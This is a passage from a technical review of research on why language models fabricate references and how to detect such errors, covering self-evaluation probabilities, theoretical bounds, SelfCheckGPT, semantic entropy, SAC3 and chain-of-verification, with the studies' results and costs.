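They call their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive" and say that consulting a publication index would be more accurate. Running every check on GPT-4's 1,000 titles cost about $74 at 2023 prices. They were more interested in why models fabricate references. If a model can pick out many of its own inventions, it already contains some of the information needed to avoid them, and a better way of generating text might use that information.

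### Can models judge their own answers in general?

The direct queries drew on earlier work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models answer questions and then judge whether their answers were right. The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, school maths, missing words and programming, but not references.

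Kadavath and colleagues gave the model a question and a proposed answer, followed by two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". They measured the probability it assigned to "(A)", which they call P(True), rather than having it write a reply. They wanted this number to separate right answers from wrong ones and to be calibrated, so that about 70% of the answers with a P(True) of 70% would be right.

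Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training), was well calibrated when the proposed answers came from existing multiple-choice tests, except near the extremes, where it was overconfident. When the model judged its own answers without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically stayed close to 50%. With 20 examples, P(True) became reasonably well calibrated.

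Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its dividing line between true and false. A model writes answers that it rates as likely, so it also tends to rate its mistakes as plausible when it judges them. Answers from smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whatever the size of the judging model. The problem of plausible mistakes applies to invented references too, because the model rated their titles as likely enough to write.

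Showing the model several of its own answers to a question helped it judge whether a given answer was correct on all the short-answer tasks, though it helped less on long answers. In one example, the question is who was the third president of the United States, and the model sees five of its attempts (James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington) before judging whether "James Monroe" is correct. Agrawal and colleagues' third direct query similarly includes extra references for comparison.

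Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether a model knows what it can answer itself or only which questions are generally hard. They took two models, A and B, with different training data and trained each to predict whether it could answer a trivia question before seeing any proposed answer. A's average confidence was 46% on questions that only A could answer and 41% on questions that only B could answer. B's was 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. Each model's confidence partly reflected what that model had learned, but the difference was only five to seven percentage points.

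These were mostly plain pretrained models, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained further to act as chatbots. In a quick test, models with some of that further training were much worse calibrated, although adjusting the temperature largely fixed this. The results therefore support the idea that a model has some usable information about its own errors, but they are weaker evidence about whether a chatbot's written "yes" is reliable.

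### How judging and generating are connected

In a 2025 paper, Adam Kalai (who also worked on the reference experiment) and his colleagues prove a mathematical link between a model's errors in writing statements and its errors in judging them. They begin with a set of plausible statements, some valid and some false, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. They use the model as a judge in a test they call "Is-It-Valid". Half the test items are valid statements sampled from the training distribution, and half are false statements picked at random. The judge accepts a statement if the model's probability of writing it is greater than one divided by the number of false statements.

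The result is:

*G* ≥ 2*J* − *V*/*F* − *δ*

*G* is the chance that the model writes a false statement, and *J* is the share of test items it misjudges. *V* and *F* are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements above the threshold and the total the training distribution assigns to them.

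The inequality follows from the two ways the judge can go wrong.

The judge may accept a false statement, but only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/*F*. Each false statement makes up exactly 1/*F* of the false half of the test. So the model's chance of writing one of the accepted falsehoods is at least the share of the false half that the judge gets wrong.

It may instead reject valid statements. Suppose it rejects 30% of the valid half of the test. Then 30% of the training distribution lies at or below the threshold, and a calibrated model also puts about 30% of its probability there. Very little of that probability can be on valid statements, because there are only *V* of them and each has a probability of at most 1/*F*, so the rest must be on false statements.

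Adding the two shares gives 2*J*, because each half is only half of the test.

The same inequality holds for questions if *V* and *F* count the valid and false answers to each one. Suppose a model has no information about certain people's birthdays and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about all the true ones, so *J* is one half. The model is not miscalibrated, so the inequality gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a model guessing among 365 dates is wrong.

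The inequality implies that a calibrated model that judges poorly must also make many errors when it writes, but not that a good judge writes few errors. For example, a model could give each person's true birthday a probability just above 1/364 and every false date slightly less. It would be a perfect judge, yet it would still write a false date more than 99% of the time. Such a model is very badly calibrated, so *δ* is large and the inequality allows it. Agrawal and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the theory, since a model can recognise many inventions that it still produces.

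The inequality also doesn't measure how well a chatbot answers "Does this paper exist?" The judge in the proof compares probabilities rather than answering questions. It is also tested on false statements picked at random, whereas a user wants to check statements the model wrote, and Kadavath and colleagues found those harder to judge.

Kalai and colleagues accept that a model can avoid making things up. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never do so. The inequality forces errors on pretrained models because pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero. Later training can move a model away from calibration and towards admitting ignorance, but they argue that the usual tests discourage this. A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" always favours guessing. They propose telling the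 model in advance that wrong answers lose points. With a penalty of nine points, guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

This may partly explain why a model writes a reference that it would reject when asked about it separately. A request for five references gives the model no reason to stop at four real ones rather than add a guess.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

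Some facts follow rules, so a model can work out cases it has never seen. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model can only learn the birthday from a text that gives it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) centres on how many such facts a model will have missed.

Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which estimates how much a sample leaves out from how many items appear in it only once. Suppose a training corpus mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about 20% of any further mentions would be of people whose birthdays aren't in the corpus. A calibrated model still gives birthdays for such people about as often as the training distribution does, but it has nothing to base the dates on. They therefore conclude that a pretrained model should get at least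 about 20% of birthdays wrong in this example.

If a model's training text never gives a person's birthday, the model has no more basis for judging a proposed date than for producing one. Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

The theorem uses the facts a model has seen once to estimate how many facts it has never seen. It allows for the model having memorised every fact it saw once. In practice, rarely mentioned facts also seem harder to check. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, had models rewrite true sentences with one detail changed, such as making a Scottish musician Irish, and then judge the true and false sentences one at a time. GPT-3.5 caught more of the false sentences when the people and things in them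 had more Wikipedia views. It caught over 80% of the errors about geography and companies, but under 40% of those about people and entertainment.

Overall, GPT-3.5 caught 21.9% of its false sentences when it answered straight away and 58.2% when it reasoned first. The precision figures imply that its false-positive rate also rose, from about 4% to 11%, so part of the gain came from flagging more sentences, true or false. The models wrote these errors on instruction, which may differ from the errors they make unprompted.

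Kalai and Vempala doubt that the theory explains invented references. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so even an uncited paper usually appears on the author's CV, an institution's website and several indexes. Apart from very recent papers, few references should appear only once in a large training corpus, so the theorem gives no reason why a model must invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, because a model has to fit a great deal besides article titles into its parameters. If so, the model did not retain information that was in its training text, and they note that even a database built only from that text could help.

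The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), an experimental follow-up, found that the numerical relationship between single-appearance facts, miscalibration and false statements varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. It warns against using the inequality to predict error rates. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that without one of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions about how regular the facts are, their lower limit becomes uninformative once the training corpus is large enough.

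Whether an obscure paper was missing from the training text or the model failed to retain it, the model is likely to name different authors each time it is asked who wrote it, just as it does for a paper that does not exist. An unaided model is therefore least able to tell real references from invented ones among little-known works, whose titles a reader is also least likely to recognise.

### Newer models

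Models still invent references when they cannot look them up. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields and searched for each one in three scholarly databases. The share with no adequate match ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because a web search found that 8 of a sample of 75 unmatched references were real. Newer versions were not always better, as the older Haiku 3.5 had a lower rate than Haiku 4.5, at 48.8%. Several of the ten were the smaller, cheaper models in their families, and the strongest models may do better.

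All ten models fabricated references more often when Naser asked for "recent and influential" works than for "seminal and foundational" ones. This fits the account of rarely seen facts, because recent papers have had less time to be cited. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, also found that restricting the publication years lowered the share of citations they could confirm, though the citations were still correctly formatted. They could confirm the existence of at most 47.5% of the citations from any of their four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet.

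These two studies measured how often models invent references, and neither repeated the questions about authors. The closest result comes from one of Naser's filters, which kept only works that came up in at least two runs of the same prompt. Of these works, 88.9% were real, which suggests that consistency is still informative in newer models. The filter is a simple way of comparing repeated answers, which researchers also do with factual claims.

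Naser also trained a small classifier to separate invented references from real ones using only features of the reference's text. Its AUC was 0.876, and 0.834 on references from models not represented in its training data. GPT-4's scores on Agrawal and colleagues' titles were about the same, though the numbers are not directly comparable, because the two tests used different references and Naser's classifier had more than a title to work with. Still, the results raise the possibility that a model answering "Does this paper exist?" is partly responding to how invented references tend to look, rather than recalling whether it has seen the paper. The author question is less open to this explanation, because a model needs more than the style of a title to give the same names three times.

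Surface cues would do little to expose a fabricated reference, such as "Attention Is All You Want", that closely copies a real one. Asking the model who wrote it might fail too, since a title like that could lead the model to name the real paper's authors.

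## Does disagreement among repeated answers reveal a fabrication?

Software can ask a model any question several times, in separate sessions, and measure how far the answers agree. This agreement is called sampling consistency, and measuring it is an unaided check. Asking a model three times who wrote a suspect title is one example.

Checking repeated answers for disagreement relies on the premise that a model tends to repeat what it has learned and vary what it makes up. *SELFCHECKGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability, because its training text probably mentioned him many times. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, but the model still writes one of them just as fluently. If it answers ten times, it calls Messi a footballer every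 time but gives John Smith several different jobs.

At a temperature of zero, a model would give nearly the same answer each time, whether or not the answer had any basis, so the methods below sample repeated answers at a temperature of 1.

### Comparing a passage with new samples

Manakul and colleagues' method, SelfCheckGPT, works on whole passages:

1. Keep the model's first answer, written at zero temperature.
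2. Give the model the same prompt *N* more times at a temperature of 1. They used 20 samples.
3. Compare each sentence of the first answer with each sample.
4. Average the results into a score for the sentence, from 0 if every sample supports it to 1 if none does.

In the most accurate version, a language model compares the sentence with one sample at a time and outputs "Yes" if the sample supports the sentence or "No" if it doesn't. If the output is "No" for 15 of the 20 samples, the sentence scores 0.75.

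To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people. They chose subjects with long Wikipedia articles to avoid very obscure ones. They labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found 27% accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% wholly wrong. The table compares five ways of scoring the sentences.

| Comparison | Finding false sentences (guessing scores 73.0) | Correlation with human scores for whole passages |
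|---|---|---|
| A language model judges whether each sample supports the sentence | 93.4 | 0.78 |
| A smaller model, trained to detect contradictions, compares the sentence with each sample | 92.5 | 0.74 |
| Software finds the word in the sentence that is rarest in the samples | 85.6 | 0.65 |
| Software writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and answers them from each sample | 84.3 | 0.61 |
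| Software measures how similar the sentence is to the closest one in each sample | 82.0 | 0.58 |

The middle column gives the area under the curve of precision against detection rate, which is roughly the average precision across all cut-offs. Flagging sentences at random would score about 73, because 73% of the sentences contained an error, so 93.4 is less impressive than it looks. In a harder test, Manakul and colleagues left out the passages that GPT-3 had entirely invented and looked only for wholly false sentences in the rest. Random flagging scored 29.7 and the best version scored 53.2, though some of its false alarms would have been sentences that were partly wrong.

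Replacing the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the correlation for whole passages from 0.78 to 0.86, and the score on the harder test from 53.2 to 65.3. One reliable paragraph was better evidence than 20 samples from the model, although a user would first have to find the right article.

SelfCheckGPT has trouble with details that the samples leave out. If the first passage mentions someone's second marriage and most of the samples don't, the comparing model should answer "No" for each sample that omits it, even if the marriage is real and no sample contradicts it.

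### Grouping answers by meaning

A model can give the same short answer in several wordings. Software that compares words would count "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as different answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore group answers by meaning before measuring disagreement. Two answers go in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question.

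They then calculate the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum runs over the groups, and *p* is the probability of each group. In the simpler version of the method, *p* is the share of answers that fall into the group. The full version calculates *p* from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of each answer, which some companies do not reveal. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly.

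Suppose a user asks a model ten times who wrote the night-shift article attributed to Halvorsen and Pike, the made-up fabrication from earlier. Four answers give one list of authors, three give a second list, two give a third, and one gives a fourth. With natural logarithms, the entropy is:

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28

Entropy is measured here in nats. Ten identical lists form a single group with *p* = 1, so the entropy is 0, because ln 1 = 0. Ten lists that all differ give ln 10, or about 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers. The user picks a cut-off and distrusts the answers to any question whose entropy is above it.

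The entropy is calculated for the whole question, so all four author lists share the score of 1.28. SelfCheckGPT would score each list separately, giving 0.6 to a first answer that matched four of ten samples and 0.9 to one that matched a single sample.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models, including three sizes of Llama 2, on five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school maths. They drew ten answers to each question and averaged the results over the 30 combinations of model and question set. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.790. Entropy without this grouping reached 0.691. P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true, reached 0.698, even though the prompt included worked examples and the model's other answers.

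For longer texts, they had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Their software split the biographies into 150 separate claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the software calculated the entropy of those three answers together with the original claim. Repeating the request for a biography would not work well, because one biography might describe a person's family and the next their career. With the questions, every new answer addresses the same fact, which avoids SelfCheckGPT's trouble with omissions. The method beat asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

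### Errors that repeat and facts that waver

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, at random. The researchers exclude errors that a model has learned from its training text, because it may repeat those every time. A model that always answers that people use 10% of their brains has a semantic entropy of zero on that question. Attributing an invented operations-research title to two real textbook authors was another repeated error.

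Drawing more samples does not help detect such errors. A hundred answers show more precisely how often a model produces a particular claim, but if it produces the same false claim nearly every time, the extra answers only confirm that it does so consistently.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, found that ChatGPT repeated errors on simple questions, consistently getting "Is pi smaller than 3.2?" wrong. In another example, a model answered three times that 3,691 is not prime, although it is. Twice it claimed that the number was divisible by 7 and 13, and once by 7 and 19. Because its reasons varied, comparing them might have caught an error that comparing the verdicts missed.

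The methods also flag true answers, because a model sometimes words the same fact differently from one answer to the next. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and one gave just 1998. The software put the second kind of answer in a separate group, because the year alone does not imply the exact date, and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

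In other cases the model recalls the fact inconsistently. ChatGPT correctly answered a question about a senator's education at zero temperature, but several of its samples at a higher temperature were wrong. Comparing the first answer with these samples would count against it, even though it was correct. The same happens when a model is asked who wrote a real but little-known paper.

### Rephrasing the question and asking a second model

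Zhang, Li and colleagues designed SAC3 to catch errors that a model repeats when asked the same question again. A language model rewrites the question in ten ways, and a further prompt filters out any version that has changed the meaning. For the question of whether 3,691 is prime, one version was "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?" The original model answers each version, and a second model can answer them too. The software then compares each new question and answer with the original pair, rather than the answers alone, because "yes" to one wording can mean the same as "no" to another.

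They tested this on GPT-3.5, with two smaller open models as the second model. Two of their four question sets were the prime-number and senator questions from the snowballing experiment. The other two were general-knowledge questions from HotpotQA and NQ-open, with answers that GPT-3.5 wrote and the researchers labelled by hand. The table shows the results with Guanaco-33b, the better of the two smaller models.

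| Check | False answers caught, primes | False answers caught, senators | AUC, HotpotQA | AUC, NQ-open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question to GPT-3.5 | 48.2% | 29.6% | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Rephrase it for GPT-3.5 | 93.2% | 97.0% | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Put the original and rephrased questions to Guanaco | 94.4% | 45.6% | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Rephrase for GPT-3.5 and also ask Guanaco | 99.4% | 85.6% | 0.870 | 0.772 |

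The percentages are detection rates on sets where every answer was false. On sets where half the answers were true, rephrasing raised the AUC from 0.659 to 0.994 for the primes and from 0.561 to 0.997 for the senators, so the method was not simply flagging every answer.

Those two results probably overstate what rephrasing can do, because every question within each set has the same right answer. If a new wording made GPT-3.5 more likely to answer "yes" about any number, the check would look just as good on the primes but would fail on numbers that are not prime. On the general-knowledge questions, where the right answer varies, rephrasing raised the AUC by only about 0.07.

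A second model helps only if it has the relevant knowledge. Guanaco improved the check on HotpotQA, but on the senator questions, adding it to rephrasing lowered the detection rate from 97.0% to 85.6%. Both second models refused to answer many of those questions. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest weighting the second model by how much the user trusts it on the subject.

Even a well-informed second model may share the first one's mistake. If thousands of web pages repeat a false belief, two models trained on the web have both probably learned it, and rewording the question is unlikely to change their answers. SAC3 can catch errors that depend on one wording or occur in only one model. The experiments did not separately test it on errors that both models had learned.

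### Results with newer models

The early papers each used their own questions and models, so their scores are hard to compare. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detection methods on the same answers from four open models, using 17 datasets. They drew five samples per question for the methods that need them, and used GPT-4o-mini to label the answers correct or incorrect. The table gives the AUCs for question answering, averaged over eight datasets.

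| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Needs repeated answers* | | | | |
| SelfCheckGPT, similarity version | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| *Needs one answer* | | | | |
| Confidence that the model states in words | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
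| Probability of the words in the answer | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Probability the model gives to its answer being false | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

These results are much less favourable to repeated answers than those in the original papers. The probability of the words in a single answer did at least as well as all three sampling methods on every model. On the two Qwen models, the probability the model assigned to its own answer being false did far better than the sampling methods, which reverses Farquhar and colleagues' ranking of P(True) and semantic entropy. Both alternatives need access to the model's probabilities. A user who sees only text can choose between repeated answers and the model's stated confidence. Repeated answers were clearly better on the Llama models but not on the Qwen models.

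Li and colleagues did not test the sampling methods at their best. They left out the version of SelfCheckGPT that uses a language model to make the comparisons, and they drew five samples instead of the ten that Farquhar and colleagues drew. Some of the questions in the test were multiple-choice or came with a passage to read. A model can get those wrong by reasoning or reading badly, and semantic entropy is not meant to detect such errors.

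No method was best on every task and model. On maths problems, semantic entropy had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.62, against 0.61 to 0.81 for the contradiction version of SelfCheckGPT. Worked solutions may be hard to group by meaning, because two correct ones can take different steps, so that neither implies the other.

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the methods still work in languages with less training text. They asked four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters factual and multiple-choice questions, and drew 20 samples for each question. They used a version of SelfCheckGPT based on word frequencies. The table shows the averages for questions about capitals, including the seats of small American counties.

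| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| AUC, SelfCheckGPT | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| AUC, semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that the detectors lose much less performance than the models do. This is true of the raw scores, but guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.21 above guessing in English and 0.09 above it in Urdu, so it lost more than half its advantage. On multiple-choice science questions, the two methods averaged only 0.59 and 0.62 in English, and 0.54 and 0.56 in Bengali.

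Their English results also suggest that repeated errors may matter more in stronger models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered more questions correctly than the 8-billion one on all five question sets, but the two sampling methods were worse at finding its errors in nine of ten comparisons. On questions about official languages, for example, SelfCheckGPT's AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.56. A classifier that Datta and colleagues trained on the models' internal activity did better on the larger model on four of the five sets, so the larger model's errors were still detectable. One explanation is that its remaining errors were more often the same each time. However, the study's two Mistral models showed no such pattern. The sampling methods did better on the larger model in five comparisons and on the smaller one in the other five. Neither study tested the strongest commercial models of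 2026.

### The cost in extra calls

Each sample requires another model call, as does each comparison made by a language model. The table shows how many calls are needed to check a one-sentence claim with the settings used in the original experiments.

| Method | New answers | Other calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, 20 samples | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| SelfCheckGPT, 4 samples | 4 | 4 | 8 |
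| Semantic entropy, 10 answers | 10 | 18 to 90 | 28 to 100 |
| SAC3 with a second model, 10 rephrasings | 21 | 32 | 53 |

Semantic entropy takes the most computation when the answers disagree. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the software compares each later answer with the first in both directions, which takes 18 calls. If all ten differ in meaning, it compares all 45 pairs, which takes up to 90 calls.

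When checking a whole passage, the same samples can be used for every sentence. Manakul and colleagues' passages averaged eight sentences, so a passage takes 20 calls to generate the samples and 160 to compare each sentence with each sample, for a total of 180, or about 23 per sentence. Using the small contradiction model for the comparisons removes those 160 calls and loses little accuracy.

Fewer samples often work nearly as well. With 4 samples instead of 20, SelfCheckGPT's correlation with human scores fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Datta and colleagues found almost no difference between 10, 15 and 20 samples, and Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that two to four rephrasings are enough in practice. To check 50 references with one question each, SelfCheckGPT would need 400 calls with 4 samples, while semantic entropy would need between 1,400 and 5,000 with ten answers.

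## Does answering separate verification questions remove errors?

Sampling consistency scores a claim and leaves the user to decide what to do about it. In chain-of-verification, a model drafts a reply, writes questions that test the draft, answers them without outside help, and revises the draft. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*.

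Their main example comes from a list that ChatGPT got wrong:

1. **Draft.** A user asks for politicians born in New York City. The model lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Michael Bloomberg and others.
2. **Plan.** The model reads the request and the draft, and writes questions to test them: Where was Hillary Clinton born? Where was Donald Trump born? Where was Michael Bloomberg born?
3. **Answer.** It answers that Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens and Bloomberg in Boston.
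4. **Revise.** It reads the draft together with the questions and answers, and writes a new list without Clinton and Bloomberg.

The experiments used Llama 65B, an open model from Meta. It had not been trained to follow instructions, so each prompt included a few worked examples of the step. In the last step, the prompt for biographies had the model keep whatever two sources agreed on. It described the verification answers as coming "from another source", although the same model had produced both.

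### What the model can see at each step

A model tends to repeat its own error when the error is in its context, so Dhuliawala and colleagues tried four versions of their method that differ in what the context contains when the model answers the verification questions.

| Version | In view when the model answers a question | How the model compares the answers with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | The draft, the other questions and the answers so far | While rewriting |
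| Two-step | The questions and the answers so far, but not the draft | While rewriting |
| Factored | That question alone | While rewriting |
| Factor-and-revise | That question alone | In a separate prompt for each question, before rewriting |

In the factor-and-revise version, the model uses a separate prompt to label each fact in the draft as consistent, partially consistent or inconsistent with the new answer. It then uses those labels to rewrite the draft.

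A verification question that doesn't test the draft's actual claim can lead the model to delete something true. In an illustration from Dhuliawala and colleagues' paper, a draft mentions the 1845 US annexation of Texas, and the model asks when Texas seceded from Mexico and answers 1836. Both dates are correct, because secession and annexation were different events, but the paper says that comparing the answer with the draft should detect an inconsistency.

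Factor-and-revise takes fewer model calls than most sampling methods. To check 50 references with one question each, it needs about 102 calls after the draft: one to plan, 50 to answer, 50 to compare and one to rewrite. SelfCheckGPT with four samples would need 400.

### What the method removed

The first test had 56 questions of the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" The correct answers came from Wikidata, a public database. Precision is the share of listed names that were correct.

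| Llama 65B | Precision of the list | Correct names per question | Wrong names per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.79 |

The joint version removed two-thirds of the wrong names. The two-step version, which hid the draft, removed more of them. It more than doubled the precision of the list but also lost over a third of the correct names.

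If we treat every change as a deletion, the two-step version deleted about 77% of the wrong names and about 36% of the correct ones. That is a good tradeoff when five names in six are wrong, as they were here. At the same rates, on a list of 100 names with only 10 wrong, it would delete about 8 wrong names and 32 correct ones.

The factored version lost fewer correct answers on harder lists, such as Mexican animated horror films or orchids found only in Vietnam. Wrong answers fell from 4.05 to 1.52 per question, while correct answers fell only from 0.55 to 0.52. The joint version lost nearly half of the correct answers.

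In the test of longer texts, Llama 65B wrote short biographies, and another model with access to documents judged what percentage of the facts were supported. The paper reports this percentage and the number of facts per biography, which can be used to estimate roughly how many facts were correct and how many were wrong.

| Llama 65B | Factuality score | Facts per biography | Correct facts (approx.) | Wrong facts (approx.) |
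|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor-and-revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Factor-and-revise removed about half of the false facts and one in twenty of the true ones. The revised biographies contained slightly fewer true facts than the drafts, so the higher score came from deleting errors rather than from adding or correcting information. The factored version answered its questions in the same way but deleted more true facts and fewer false ones. Factor-and-revise therefore seems to do better because it explicitly compares each fact with the answer to its verification question.

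Verification can also add correct answers that the model's draft missed. On 418 short questions with more than one answer, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year, the factored version raised the share of correct answers that the model found from 0.38 to 0.46, which deletion alone could not do. Precision also rose, from 0.40 to 0.50.

### Why separate questions help

Only about 17% of the names on Llama 65B's Wikidata lists were correct. When the model answered a separate verification question about each name, about 70% of its answers were right. The second figure measures whether the model got facts about the names right, rather than whether the names belonged on a list, but the results still show that the model often had the information to reject a name it had just written.

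A likely reason is that the model's training texts support one task better than the other. Texts about Michael Bloomberg often give his birthplace, so the model has many examples to use when a question names him. Far fewer texts list politicians by birthplace, so a model asked for such a list includes politicians associated with New York for any reason, including having been its mayor.

The 70% accuracy also helps explain why correct names were lost. A correct name stays on the list only if the model gets the birthplace right, so a model that is wrong 30% of the time should lose roughly 30% of its correct names. Llama 65B lost 36%. Wrong names are easier to catch because any birthplace other than New York removes them, even a false one, such as Chicago for Bloomberg.

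The form of the question also affected precision. On the harder lists, the factored version reached a precision of 0.22 with open questions, 0.19 with yes-or-no questions that the model wrote, and 0.16 with a fixed template for asking whether an item answers the original question. The joint version scored 0.15 with both open and yes-or-no questions. The differences are small for a test of 55 questions, but some exchanges with ChatGPT show how they could arise. ChatGPT correctly answered 29 July 1957 when asked when the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born, but said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957. It also agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, then said in the same reply that he was born in a Washington hospital.

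An open question doesn't include a date or city for the model to confirm. Agrawal and colleagues used their question about authors for the same reason.

### Rare facts, including most references

Dhuliawala and colleagues compared the biographies their method produced with those from PerplexityAI, a service that searches the web. PerplexityAI's factuality score was 61.6, well below the 71.4 for factor-and-revise, but its biographies contained about 41 facts each, of which roughly 25 were correct. Length alone probably does not explain the lower score, because cutting another model's long biographies to ten sentences barely changed their scores. PerplexityAI did better on very rare facts, though Llama 65B with chain-of-verification did better on more frequent ones.

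An ordinary journal article's authors and year are rare facts. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) measures how often models get each field of a reference right. When Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, wrote five references at a time, 39.1% of the titles matched a real record but only 9.3% of the author fields did, and 4.3% of the references were right in every field. A verification question about authors would test this model on its weakest field. The model would probably answer wrongly for many real papers, and the revision would then delete those references.

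Open questions about references can also presuppose that the reference exists, a problem that does not arise with politicians. For example, "Who wrote 'Consecutive night shifts and medication errors in hospital nurses'?" presupposes that someone wrote it. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested how models respond to such questions. They built more than 60,000 plausible names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "Methods in Intelligent Human" for a conference, and kept only those that did not appear in a text collection of over two trillion word pieces. When asked directly whether the named things existed, six small and mid-sized open models failed to deny or question their existence 16.2% of the time. When asked what the names meant, the models gave an explanation 33.4% of the time.

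By this measure the yes-or-no question works better. This seems to contradict Dhuliawala and colleagues, but the two experiments score an invented answer differently. Jung and Gonen count any information about a non-existent thing as a failure. In chain-of-verification, an invented answer can expose a fabrication if it disagrees with the draft. If the draft credits the night-shift paper to Halvorsen and Pike but the model names two other people in a separate session, the comparison should flag the reference. The check fails if the model repeats the same names, as happened with the invented operations-research textbook.

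Asking a model directly whether a work exists is less reliable when the work is rare. Across eight models, how often a model declined to answer questions about invented things correlated strongly with how often it declined for rare real things (0.755), and much less with how often it declined for common ones (0.322). A model that often declines to describe invented papers may therefore also decline to describe obscure real ones.

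### Later tests of the method

The original experiments used one model from early 2023. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) tests factor-and-revise on two Llama 3.1 models, using four sets of requests for long factual answers. Its score combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims, so a short answer loses points even if everything in it is true.

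| | LongFact | Fava | AlpacaFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.3 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 37.1 |
| With chain-of-verification | 63.8 | 49.5 | 61.5 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1 | 51.0 | 65.3 | 28.9 |
| With chain-of-verification | 44.1 | 38.7 | 51.3 | 25.1 |

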